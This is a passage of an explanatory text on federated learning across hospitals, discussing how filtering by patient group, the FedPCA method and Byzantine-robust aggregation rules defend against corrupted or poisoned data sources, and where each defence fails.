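The simplest remedy is to filter adult and children's hospitals separately, then train one model on all the sources that pass. D and E then have only each other as possible neighbours, but each needs just one, so the filter keeps both. However, each group now needs its own majority of honest hospitals. Suppose there are six hospitals for adults and three for children, and two of the nine are corrupted. If both corrupted hospitals are children's hospitals and an intruder has altered their data in the same way, the filter keeps them and drops the only honest source of children's data. If a group has just two hospitals and they disagree, the filter drops both.

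The learner must also form the groups from reliable information it had before measuring any distances. If it grouped files by similarity, several forged files that agreed with each other would form their own group and pass. An attacker could also register a fictitious children's hospital, since outvoting the honest members of a small group takes few accomplices.

When every hospital treats both children and adults, the learner can compare children's records separately from adults'. This doesn't require a separate group of hospitals, but each comparison uses less data. If 400 of a hospital's 1,000 patients are children, an estimation error of 1/√n rises from 0.032 to 0.05, so the threshold for children must be looser.

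In *FedPCA*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025) try to distinguish rare data from false labels directly. A shared model has a high loss on both, so giving high-loss sources more weight amplifies the errors, and giving them less weight neglects the rare data. Wu and colleagues add a measure of how clearly the model's internal features fall into separate clusters, which doesn't depend on the labels. Rare data usually have a high loss and poorly separated clusters, because they are hard for the model. If the loss is high but the clusters are well separated, the labels are probably wrong. The method uses the two measures to sort sources into three groups. It then either drops the suspicious group's data or keeps only the examples on which the model is confident and replaces their labels with the model's own answers.

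This worked on three image collections, but it assumes that only the labels are false. An intruder who can also rewrite the inputs could imitate a hospital with rare patients. A small reference set of children's records would help against such an intruder, if someone can verify the records.

Better rules for combining updates can reduce the error caused by differences between honest participants, but they can't eliminate it. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) shows that two common rules, which limit the influence of distant updates, give biased results when honest data differ strongly and many participants are corrupted. The rule it proposes instead achieves the best possible order of error, but that error still grows as honest participants differ more.

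Personal models, one for each source, rely least on honest sources being alike, because the other sources don't have to use the model a corrupted source chooses. They suit hospitals that will each use their own model and have enough records to train or at least check it. A new hospital without records cannot check a model, and a company that wants to release one model to the public still has to decide whose data to include.
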